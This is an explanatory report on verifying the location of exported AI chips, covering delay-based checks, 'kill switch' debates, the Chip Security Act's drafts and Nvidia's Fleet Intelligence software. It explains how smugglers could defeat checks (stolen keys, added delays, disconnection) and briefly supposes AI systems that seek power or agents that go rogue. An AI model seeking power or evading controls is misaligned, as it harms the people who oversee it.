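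Server labels are unreliable too. Allen cites a report that smugglers expecting an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. Brass and Aarne's proposal depends on a secret key inside the chip, which is much harder to copy than a label.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

IAPS considered GPS and network addresses before settling on delay-based location verification. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centres, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. Network addresses are also easy to disguise. Timing is harder to cheat because no signal can travel faster than light. IAPS left some details open, but a check could work like this:

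1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, as in remote attestation, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
3. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
4. Other servers do the same. The chip must lie within every server's limit, so it passes if the area where all the limits overlap includes no part of a forbidden country.

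If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel at *v* kilometres per millisecond, the greatest possible distance is

*D* = *v* × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 kilometres. The larger limit is safer because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre.

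IAPS illustrated the method with real internet measurements. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest server is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of the server and rules out China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. That gives officials a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

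The Tokyo chip passes only narrowly. Tokyo is about 400 kilometres from Osaka, but the limit is more than twice that distance because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. If the test assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,400 kilometres. That range includes part of north-eastern China, so the chip would fail even though its owner is honest. IAPS thought that this stricter test might wrongly fail chips more than half the time. Placing more servers near the chips would help, especially in East Asia, where many permitted data centres are close to China.

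### Ways to cheat the timing

Delaying the reply does not help a smuggler pass this test, because a slower reply only raises the limit on how far the chip could be from the server. Renting a private fibre line would avoid the detours, but even a perfectly straight line from Shanghai to Osaka would give a limit of about 1,360 kilometres, the real distance. A smuggler would need a radio or laser link to get a lower limit, and the speed-of-light limit accounts for those.

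An undated follow-up, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes more precise limits. The servers would time signals among themselves to learn how far a signal usually travels in a given time. Each would then test the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal down. In published experiments, similar methods had a median error of less than 100 kilometres.

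This precision weakens the physical guarantee, since a private line might be faster than the servers are calibrated for. Selective delays also help a cheat more if the method estimates a chip's most likely position instead of only limiting where it could be. IAPS cites experiments in which added delay shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

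Even the strictest timing check would fail if someone stole the chip's key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. IAPS therefore recommended a central registry, as Shavit had, so that officials would know which chips should be responding. The follow-up adds that officials should compare readings taken over hours or days before accusing anyone, because network faults can make a chip that has not been smuggled look suspicious.

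IAPS expected a basic system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would need a few dozen servers at most and probably no new hardware in the chips. A later IAPS estimate, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is still very little compared with the value of the chips in the Supermicro case.

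### The CNAS primer and Foster's plan

CNAS recommended location checks in its December 2024 primer on hardware-enabled mechanisms. It gave the example of chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. If the chips replied quickly enough to a server in Australia, they could not be in China.

CNAS wanted to reward manufacturers for adding the feature. It suggested that the Commerce Department could presume approval for applications to sell chips with secure location checks to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and presume denial for chips without them. The primer also mentions a more forceful version in which the chip itself times the exchange and slows down if it cannot show that it is outside a forbidden country. This version would need much better protection against tampering, because the owner could attack the chip's clock.

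In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed chips, announced a plan that went further. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules, one requiring that chips be tracked after sale and the other preventing chips from starting up unless properly licensed.

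If a lawfully owned chip failed a location check by mistake, officials would have one more case to investigate, but a mistaken failure of the licence check at start-up would leave the owner unable to use an expensive machine. Reuters also described blocking chips as technically harder than tracking them, and Foster said he was ready to discuss with manufacturers how they would do it.

Tracking had support from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, favoured requiring it, and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, backed Foster's bill. Tim Fist, who had co-written the CNAS primer, told Reuters that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. He said a country-level check would at least separate chips that were very probably where they should be from those that needed further investigation. The Chip Security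 Act was introduced later that month.

### Why attention moved

The growth of smuggling explains politicians' interest in governing chips through their hardware better than it explains researchers' interest. Brass and Aarne published their proposal on 6 May 2024, about two months before *The Wall Street Journal* described the smuggling in detail and three months before *The New York Times* and *The Information* did. They relied on an October 2023 IAPS study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which found that smuggling was limited but might grow, so they were planning for a problem they expected.

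By the time CNAS and Foster acted, there was much more evidence of smuggling. CNAS's primer cites the newspaper investigations, and Foster told Reuters, "This is not an imaginary future problem." Reuters also linked the new urgency to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had strongly challenged American ones. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had built its models with Nvidia chips that US rules barred from sale to China.

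Smuggling could equally have justified offline licences, but attention settled on location checks, which needed little that chips did not already have. CNAS had recommended the checks for immediate use. Foster said that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. James Petrie, by then at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary key was already in its processors. The institute supports such mechanisms and is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

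Later research supported the choice of timing checks. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, compared them with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. But low cost cannot fully explain Foster's plan, because it also included the harder task of blocking unlicensed chips.

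The third explanation is that Washington's priorities had changed less than the sequence of proposals suggests. Reports from CNAS and RAND had already put export control first in January 2024, before the location paper and the main newspaper investigations. The US government also had no treaty project to abandon. The larger change came between Shavit's paper in March 2023 and those two reports. After that, the proposals mainly narrowed from a range of possible export controls to the one that seemed easiest to introduce.

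Funding and authorship fit this third explanation fairly well. CNAS acknowledged support for its primer from DALHAP Investments, through RAND, and one of the primer's authors worked on it as an IAPS fellow. Meanwhile, ARIA and Longview Philanthropy were still funding devices that might support a treaty. None of this shows that a funder abandoned treaty verification for work against smuggling.

While lawmakers concentrated on smuggling, many of the researchers also kept working on treaties. Aarne helped design flexHEG a few months after writing about chip location, and in July 2025 co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* with Trager, Reuel and colleagues. The same month, Kulp and Heim, who had co-written RAND's January 2024 paper on export controls, joined Baker and colleagues in writing about international agreements.

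### What treaty advocates gained and lost

Some groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI supported the narrower measure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of an AI safety nonprofit, cited the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and argued that every chip sold to an adversary was one fewer for American companies. These arguments were more likely to persuade Congress than arguments for a treaty, since nobody was negotiating one.

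Location checks could also provide parts of a treaty system. Inspectors would need a registry and chips that could prove their identity, as Shavit had proposed. IAPS suggested that regulators could compare chips' locations with the registry and look for large clusters that might be training models. But it warned that finding clusters would be impractical unless locations were accurate to within several kilometres, which is far more precise than ruling out China requires.

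Knowing every chip's location would not answer the main questions of a treaty. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that states might need to confirm that a developer released a powerful model widely only after others had assessed its risks. Security would also be a problem. Shavit had assumed that a treaty member would fear getting caught, but IAPS placed treaty verification in the setting CNAS described as openly adversarial, along with the hardest export-control cases. If IAPS is right, a software check that depends on a key the owner holds would not be enough.

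The focus on smuggling also tied this work to American policy towards China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks made sense as a policy only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted it would care for much longer. A treaty would need China's consent, but China had already criticised the tracking proposal by August 2025, according to Reuters.

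## The "kill switch" dispute

A kill switch is a way to disable a chip remotely. Some of the hardware-enabled mechanisms proposed since 2023 would do this. Others, such as location checks, would not, but the term has become a common public name for all of them. Journalists were using it by early 2024. By August 2025, Nvidia, the Chinese government and members of Congress were arguing over whether American AI chips had kill switches or soon would.

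### Headlines about the 2024 papers

In the press release for its January 2024 report, CNAS (2024) used the mild name "on-chip governance" and stressed that the approach would protect users' privacy. *Wired* chose a more dramatic headline, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, for an article in which Knight (2024) explained that a regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew a chip's licence. The CNAS report proposed such licences, but other parts of its design, such as signed reports about a training run, could not stop a chip.

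The headlines departed further from the February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing computing power. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper described all the ideas as exploratory. It began with a global chip registry, then mentioned limits on connections between chips and a "start switch" shared by several parties. Much further down, it mentioned remote disabling for "extreme circumstances". HotHardware put remote disabling in its headline, *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, and said regulators could shut down an AI that began misbehaving. Sastry and colleagues had written about disabling chips whose operators broke the rules, which does not require the chip to recognise a misbehaving AI.

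Other coverage followed the paper more closely. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* presented kill switches as one option alongside the registry, and warned that a criminal who gained control of one could disable legitimate users' chips. Shah (2024), in *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like*, left "kill switch" out of the headline and called the ideas exploratory.

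Sastry and colleagues had themselves mentioned "kill switches" when they warned that remote enforcement could create security risks, so journalists did not invent the comparison. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses a similar term and describes the 2024 offline licence as an earlier, firmware-based off-switch. Ansari calls Petrie's newer design a hardware kill switch. The name is fair for those designs, but it became misleading when people also applied it to registries, signed reports and location checks.

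### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 the Chinese government voiced the same fear about the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US export limits. The US government had blocked its sale that spring and had just agreed to let sales resume.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden ways into a device that let the manufacturer control it or collect its data. It advised people in sensitive jobs to consider Chinese chips and operating systems. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that days later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification on advanced AI chips.

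On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents. The regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) described the lawmakers' call as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, also linked the summons to the bill.

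Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In early August, Nvidia published a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

On 10 August a social-media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 unsafe and said a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Nvidia denied this too, Gülen (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip "back doors" for China*. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause production.

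In its statement, the regulator did not name an expert, describe a test or identify a faulty component. Schneier (2025) noted the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* without endorsing it. A reader added a quotation from Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail.

The regulator may have had in mind a May 2025 Reuters report on Foster's plan, in which experts said that Nvidia's chips already had much of the tracking technology. But Reuters described blocking chips as harder, so the report does not support calling remote shutdown mature. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips might support an offline licence within a year, which implies that they did not yet support one.

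Nvidia's denial is compatible with most of what American researchers had said, because a chip can contain the parts needed for a licensing mechanism without having the mechanism itself. Nvidia had limited its customers' hardware before, when it made some gaming cards mine Ethereum at half speed, but it announced that limit and needed no remote command to apply it.

Chinese buyers still could not easily confirm the denial, because the chip's full design is secret. The flexHEG proposal called for a separate processor with a published design for much the same reason.

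### Which mechanisms can stop a chip

People have since used "kill switch" even more loosely. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, applied it to a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models costing at least $100 million to train, regardless of the chips they run on. Two months later, Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, used the term for Nvidia's Sentry, which quarantines AI agents that cross a security boundary but doesn't give a foreign government control over anyone's chips.

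The table sorts the main proposals by what they can do to a chip. Geofencing, which the Chip Security Act mentions by name, makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

| Mechanism | Effect on the chip | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | None | No |
| Stored fingerprints of model weights | Records what the chip held in memory | No |
| Remote attestation | Reports the chip's identity and software | No |
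| Delay-based location verification | Reports how far away the chip could be | No |
| CNAS's security module | Blocks a chip with altered or outdated firmware | Yes, until the owner updates it |
| RAND's fixed set | Slows exchanges with outside chips | Only if it detects tampering |
| Geofencing | Stops or slows a chip in the wrong place | Yes |
| Operating licence or embedded off-switch | Stops or slows a chip when its permission runs out | Yes, after a delay |
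| FlexHEG | Checks computations against agreed rules | Only if the rules allow it |

None of these relies on an official sending a signal to shut down a distant chip, as the term "kill switch" suggests. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because an owner can block a stop signal.

As for the accusation against Nvidia, the H20's owners would have noticed if the chip had needed regular renewals, because they would have had to supply them. A hidden stop command is harder to rule out. It would fail on a chip cut off from outside networks, but it might work on a connected chip whose owner did not know to block it.

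The line between reporting and stopping is also less firm than the table makes it look, because a manufacturer that can update a chip's firmware could start with a location check and add a penalty later. CNAS had already suggested both dormant features and a chip that slows down when it fails a location check. A buyer may therefore understand what a location check does today and still have reason to worry about what it could lead to.

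### The case against remote control

Nvidia mainly argues that anyone who captures a control built for one government could use it. The company calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and lists uses of its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to repair them. A kill switch would be a deliberate flaw, and no update could remove it if it were part of the hardware. Nvidia compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company also cites the Clipper chip as a warning.

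A thief who stole the key that signs licences could keep forbidden chips running but, unlike someone who captured a stop button, could not use the key to shut down anyone's chips. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals. Suppose every licence lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly. An attack that blocked all renewals for a week would stop about 23% of the chips, but none would stop if every owner renewed at least a week early. Early renewal makes the scheme safer for honest owners, but it also lets a smuggler's chips run longer after the government discovers them.

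The Chip Security Act applies to export-controlled products, and a July 2025 draft would have let the Commerce Department narrow it to products for AI data centres. Such a rule would cover few medical scanners and no game consoles, which weakens some of Nvidia's examples. But hospitals and transport systems rely on data centres, so a large failure there could still disrupt them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, makes a similar argument against location checks. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries as elsewhere, so an attacker who found a flaw in the checking software might be able to locate chips in sensitive government or military systems, or break into those systems and disrupt them. Flaws fixed in newer chips would remain in older ones for years.

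The Center also thinks that accurate locations might be of little use. A chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model, and a timed reply would look the same in both cases. This is true, but the check was never meant to identify users, and an official could still use it to notice that a chip had left Singapore.

The Center expects foreign customers who distrust the feature to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The H20 affair partly supports this. China's regulator cited American proposals to track chips when it acted against the H20, although no one has shown that the chip had such a feature. The proposals alone therefore gave Nvidia's Chinese customers an official reason for doubt.

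Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine on a company at only 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). Losing customers would cost far more. The same regulator opened a security review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of important infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them.

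But the H20 is poor evidence of how buyers would behave without government pressure. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, and they had other reasons to favour domestic chips. Geopolitechs also reports that scepticism about the H20 had risen sharply after US cabinet members publicly called it outdated and said selling it would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. A data-centre company in Japan or Germany faces none of this pressure. Nvidia, the Center and the bill's supporters cite no survey of such buyers or of the public, so their predictions about sales are based on argument and the Clipper precedent.

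### The case for location checks

Supporters of the bill reply that it does not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a timed exchange of signals cannot alter a chip's performance. A chip moved to a forbidden country would fail the check but keep computing as before. The software also would not see the owner's models, data or calculations, which distinguishes it from Clipper, whose purpose was to let the police listen to calls.

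The Fund also argues that customers have already accepted most of what the check requires. Nvidia sells remote attestation as a way to protect confidential data, and data-centre operators already monitor the temperature and power use of each chip. Power use can reveal when a company is training a model, which is more sensitive information than the region a chip is in. Under the Fund's version of the scheme, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

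Even controls that limit a chip have commercial precedents. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which unlocks some functions of a processor only after the customer buys a licence. The precedent is limited because Intel's customer pays for an extra function and knows the terms, whereas the holder of a chip with an operating licence could lose functions already paid for if a government changed its mind.

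To counter Nvidia, the Fund quotes the company's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional", which comes directly before this phrase in the original. A check required by law is not optional in the ordinary sense, even if the owner runs the software. Nvidia does not otherwise discuss location checks in the statement. It does not name the Chip Security Act, and it comes closest to the subject when it rejects "find my phone" as a model for a GPU kill switch.

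Location checks are a limited deterrent because a failed check does nothing to the chip. A smuggler who has already got the chip to China risks only being detected and perhaps losing the ability to buy more. That may be enough to deter a cloud company with a reputation and future orders to protect, but it does much less to deter a shell company that expects to disappear. A mechanism that could stop the chip from working would be a stronger deterrent, but most of Nvidia's objections would apply to it.

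Some researchers accept those objections but still think a kill switch is justified for certain dangers. Petrie's off-switch paper describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. A government would then want to stop many chips quickly, and knowing where they were would not be enough. This argument supports a kill switch for preventing a catastrophe, but gives little support for using one to catch smugglers.

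### The clause in the Chip Security Act

The dispute affected the bill's wording. A draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, published as the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), includes a rule of interpretation stating that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermines its cybersecurity. The next item states that the Act does not require a hardware-based location check, which leaves room for one in software.

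The clause was in the 15 July draft, 16 days before China summoned Nvidia and about three weeks before Nvidia's long statement, so Congress did not write it in response to either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's critique of the bill as introduced in May does not mention such a clause, which suggests that the drafters added it between May and mid-July. The draft marks changes to earlier wording, and the paragraph has been relettered at least once, so some form of the clause may be slightly older than 15 July.

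The Center had good reason to be suspicious of the original bill. The Senate version required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center read as leading to a kill switch. The study itself mandated nothing, but the bill also provided for the Commerce Department to require further mechanisms if the study found them appropriate. The new clause makes it much harder to read that power as an instruction to disable chips.

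The Action Fund goes further and says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which overstates the clause. The clause states only what the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require, and it does not limit any power the department may have under other laws. It also would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one, so it does not guarantee foreign buyers that their chips will never be switched off.

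Even so, the clause separates the two parts of Foster's May 2025 plan. The Act would require chips' locations to be verified, by signals or other means such as inspections, but it would not require anyone to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. Foster nevertheless became a cosponsor.

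## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software, 2025 to 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the US House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. Bill Foster and six other members from both parties were original cosponsors. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location checks on AI chips sold abroad. Over the next 13 months, redrafts gave the department more time and let companies comply without any new feature in the chip. Meanwhile, Nvidia built its own location software, and by the end of November 2026 it was telling some customers they had to use it.

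### The bill as introduced

Huizenga's version of the bill in the US House of Representatives gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. The chips would need it before anyone exported them or moved them within or between foreign countries. Commerce could choose any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. This favoured existing methods, as did the deadline, because 180 days is too short to redesign a chip.

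Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was not at the place named in its licence application or had gone to a different user. They would have to report tampering too, including attempts to fool the location check.

The bill also left room for much stronger controls. Commerce would have a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. For each method, Commerce would examine the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the risk of new security flaws. It would also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale, which was Rohlf's main question about the 2024 designs.

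If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two years of finishing the study. The first version could therefore have led to compute metering or operating licences on exported chips about three years after enactment.

### What the redrafts changed

A draft dated July 2025 from the US House of Representatives doubled the first deadline to a year. It also replaced a requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a security mechanism with one that they be "secured by" it, and listed things that would count:

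- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular declarations by an American company that it can account for all its chips and has kept secure control of them
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server
- anything else that Commerce finds can verify a chip's location with significant confidence.

Only the third of these requires the chip to do anything. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia might comply by declaring that its chips were still there. Relying on a declaration makes sense for a company that has a reputation to lose and closely controls its buildings, but it is a much weaker method if Commerce doesn't check the declarations it accepts.

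The July draft also removed workload verification and changes to a chip's functions from the list of things to study, and contained the clause about kill switches. Commerce was to look for "enhancements" to location checks and encourage companies to adopt them, perhaps by processing their licence applications faster.

In August 2025, Huizenga prepared much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was plainly unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to complete its study but required a report on the results after one year, and a drafter had left the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" beside a passage on record-keeping.

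Two more versions followed in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one in March, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it at length. Huizenga offered the other in June as an amendment to the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
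| Deadline for first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support |
| Reports to BIS | Required on credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | Required when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to such a destination | Commerce may require them |
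| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years, then annually for three years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Although other changes weakened the bill, the March 2026 text strengthened its reporting rule. Under the 2025 versions, a company had to report only if it learned something suspicious, and a chip that had simply stopped responding might not have qualified. The March text required a company to report any chip that its checks could not clear after a reasonable time for repairs. This rule was much better suited to catching smuggling, because a smuggler is likely to disconnect the chip. The June amendment made the reporting rule optional, which undid most of the improvement.

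The change from "location" to "destination of concern" narrowed the bill. The term means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the Commerce Department adds. If a company in Thailand bought chips under licence and secretly resold them to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, the May 2025 version would have required the exporter to report any credible information about the resale. Under the 2026 versions, a check could end once it showed that the chips had not gone to China. Other export rules might still forbid the resale, but this bill would do less to uncover it.

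The June amendment let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, Commerce could accept a declaration from a trusted company in Japan but require timed signals in a country with more smuggling. It could also waive any requirement if it made two findings. The first was that the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The second was that using all its existing export-control powers had not dealt adequately with foreign chips outside the scheme. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

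If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of the year. The original version would have required location checks by the end of June 2027. Commerce could wait until the end of 2030 or later to require stronger mechanisms, or never require them.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects to these delays and to the text's call for "periodic" rather than random audits, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The worry is realistic, given the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia. Commerce could solve the problem by writing detailed rules that require some visits at short notice.

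### From committee to the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The committee sent the bill forward by a recorded vote of 42 to 0, according to the legislative record of the US House of Representatives. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead, which may be because committees sometimes hold a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the day.

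The unanimous vote suggests that opposition to the bill came mostly from industry rather than from either party. Huizenga said the bill directly supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July 2025, the plan had recommended exploring location verification, but it did not ask Congress to make it compulsory.

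By mid-July 2026 the administration had still not taken a public position on the Chip Security Act. That month several sources told reporters that the senators managing the Senate's defence bill would add the act to it by amendment, according to a report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The same amendment contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so a measure attached to one has a much better chance of passing than it would alone. But Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on this one, because of its cost and the war with Iran.

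The chip measures gained support in the autumn as lawmakers examined China's access to American hardware more closely. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because the Senate version of the Chip Security Act had gone to his committee.

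On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. Lawmakers had also negotiated over companion measures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that one of these, the MATCH Act, was softer than it had been at first. He also said the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

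### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In August 2025, Nvidia rejected "find my phone" as a model for controlling its chips. By December it had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, summarising a Reuters report, describes the software as optional for customers to install, initially for Blackwell chips. Nvidia presented it as a way for data-centre operators to track the condition and inventory of their chips.

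The software combines two techniques researchers had proposed. The first is remote attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine and which chip it is. This uses the chip's confidential-computing features, which Nvidia sells to protect customers' data. The software also measures how long messages take to travel between the customer's site and Nvidia's servers, and a short delay limits how far away the site can be. Attestation doesn't show where the chip is, but without it the timing would locate a computer without showing that the chip was in it.

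The software's resistance to cheating, which matters more for enforcement than for managing inventory, depends partly on which machine times the delay. According to The Decoder, the installed software measures it. If the clock runs on the customer's machine, a dishonest customer might alter the reading. IAPS wanted the distant server to run the clock and the chip to sign each reply. The location estimate is about as accurate as those from other internet services, which is probably good enough to distinguish Germany from China but could be less conclusive near China's borders.

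The bigger weakness of Nvidia's location software in 2025 was that it was optional, and a customer planning to divert chips would not choose to install it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

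At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they were based outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software would verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate about export controls.

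The choice of customers fits the evidence about smuggling fairly well. Cloud companies were one of the two smuggling routes in CNAS's 2025 simulation, and Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the unaccounted-for chips, was also a cloud provider. If this requirement had applied to Megaspeed, and Nvidia had known how many chips Megaspeed had bought, the missing ones should have stood out because they did not report, though an investigator would still have needed to find them.

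The requirement is much less effective against the other smuggling route CNAS describes, in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers. These buyers may not be cloud providers, and Nvidia may never deal with them. A cloud provider that refuses to comply can lose future supplies, but that is little threat to a company that plans to disappear. A contract also doesn't help with chips that smugglers have already moved. A law could make exporters check a wider range of buyers and penalize those that fail to, though it would also struggle with chips already in China.

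On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A year earlier, the company had sold it as a management tool. Huang also said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

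That statement is about what Nvidia believed, so it gives little indication of how many of its chips reached China, because a company can sell in good faith to a buyer who lies. But the statement undercuts any argument that Nvidia's own screening of customers is sufficient. Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

At the same hearing, Scott said that Chinese developers were reportedly making remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He also said "that door must be slammed shut", referring to chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fleet Intelligence could help with chips going to China, but not with remote use.

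### Comparing ways to find a chip

The case for both the bill and Nvidia's software depends on location checks being worth their cost. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET tested whether they are in a study that Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026. They considered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timed signals and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to.

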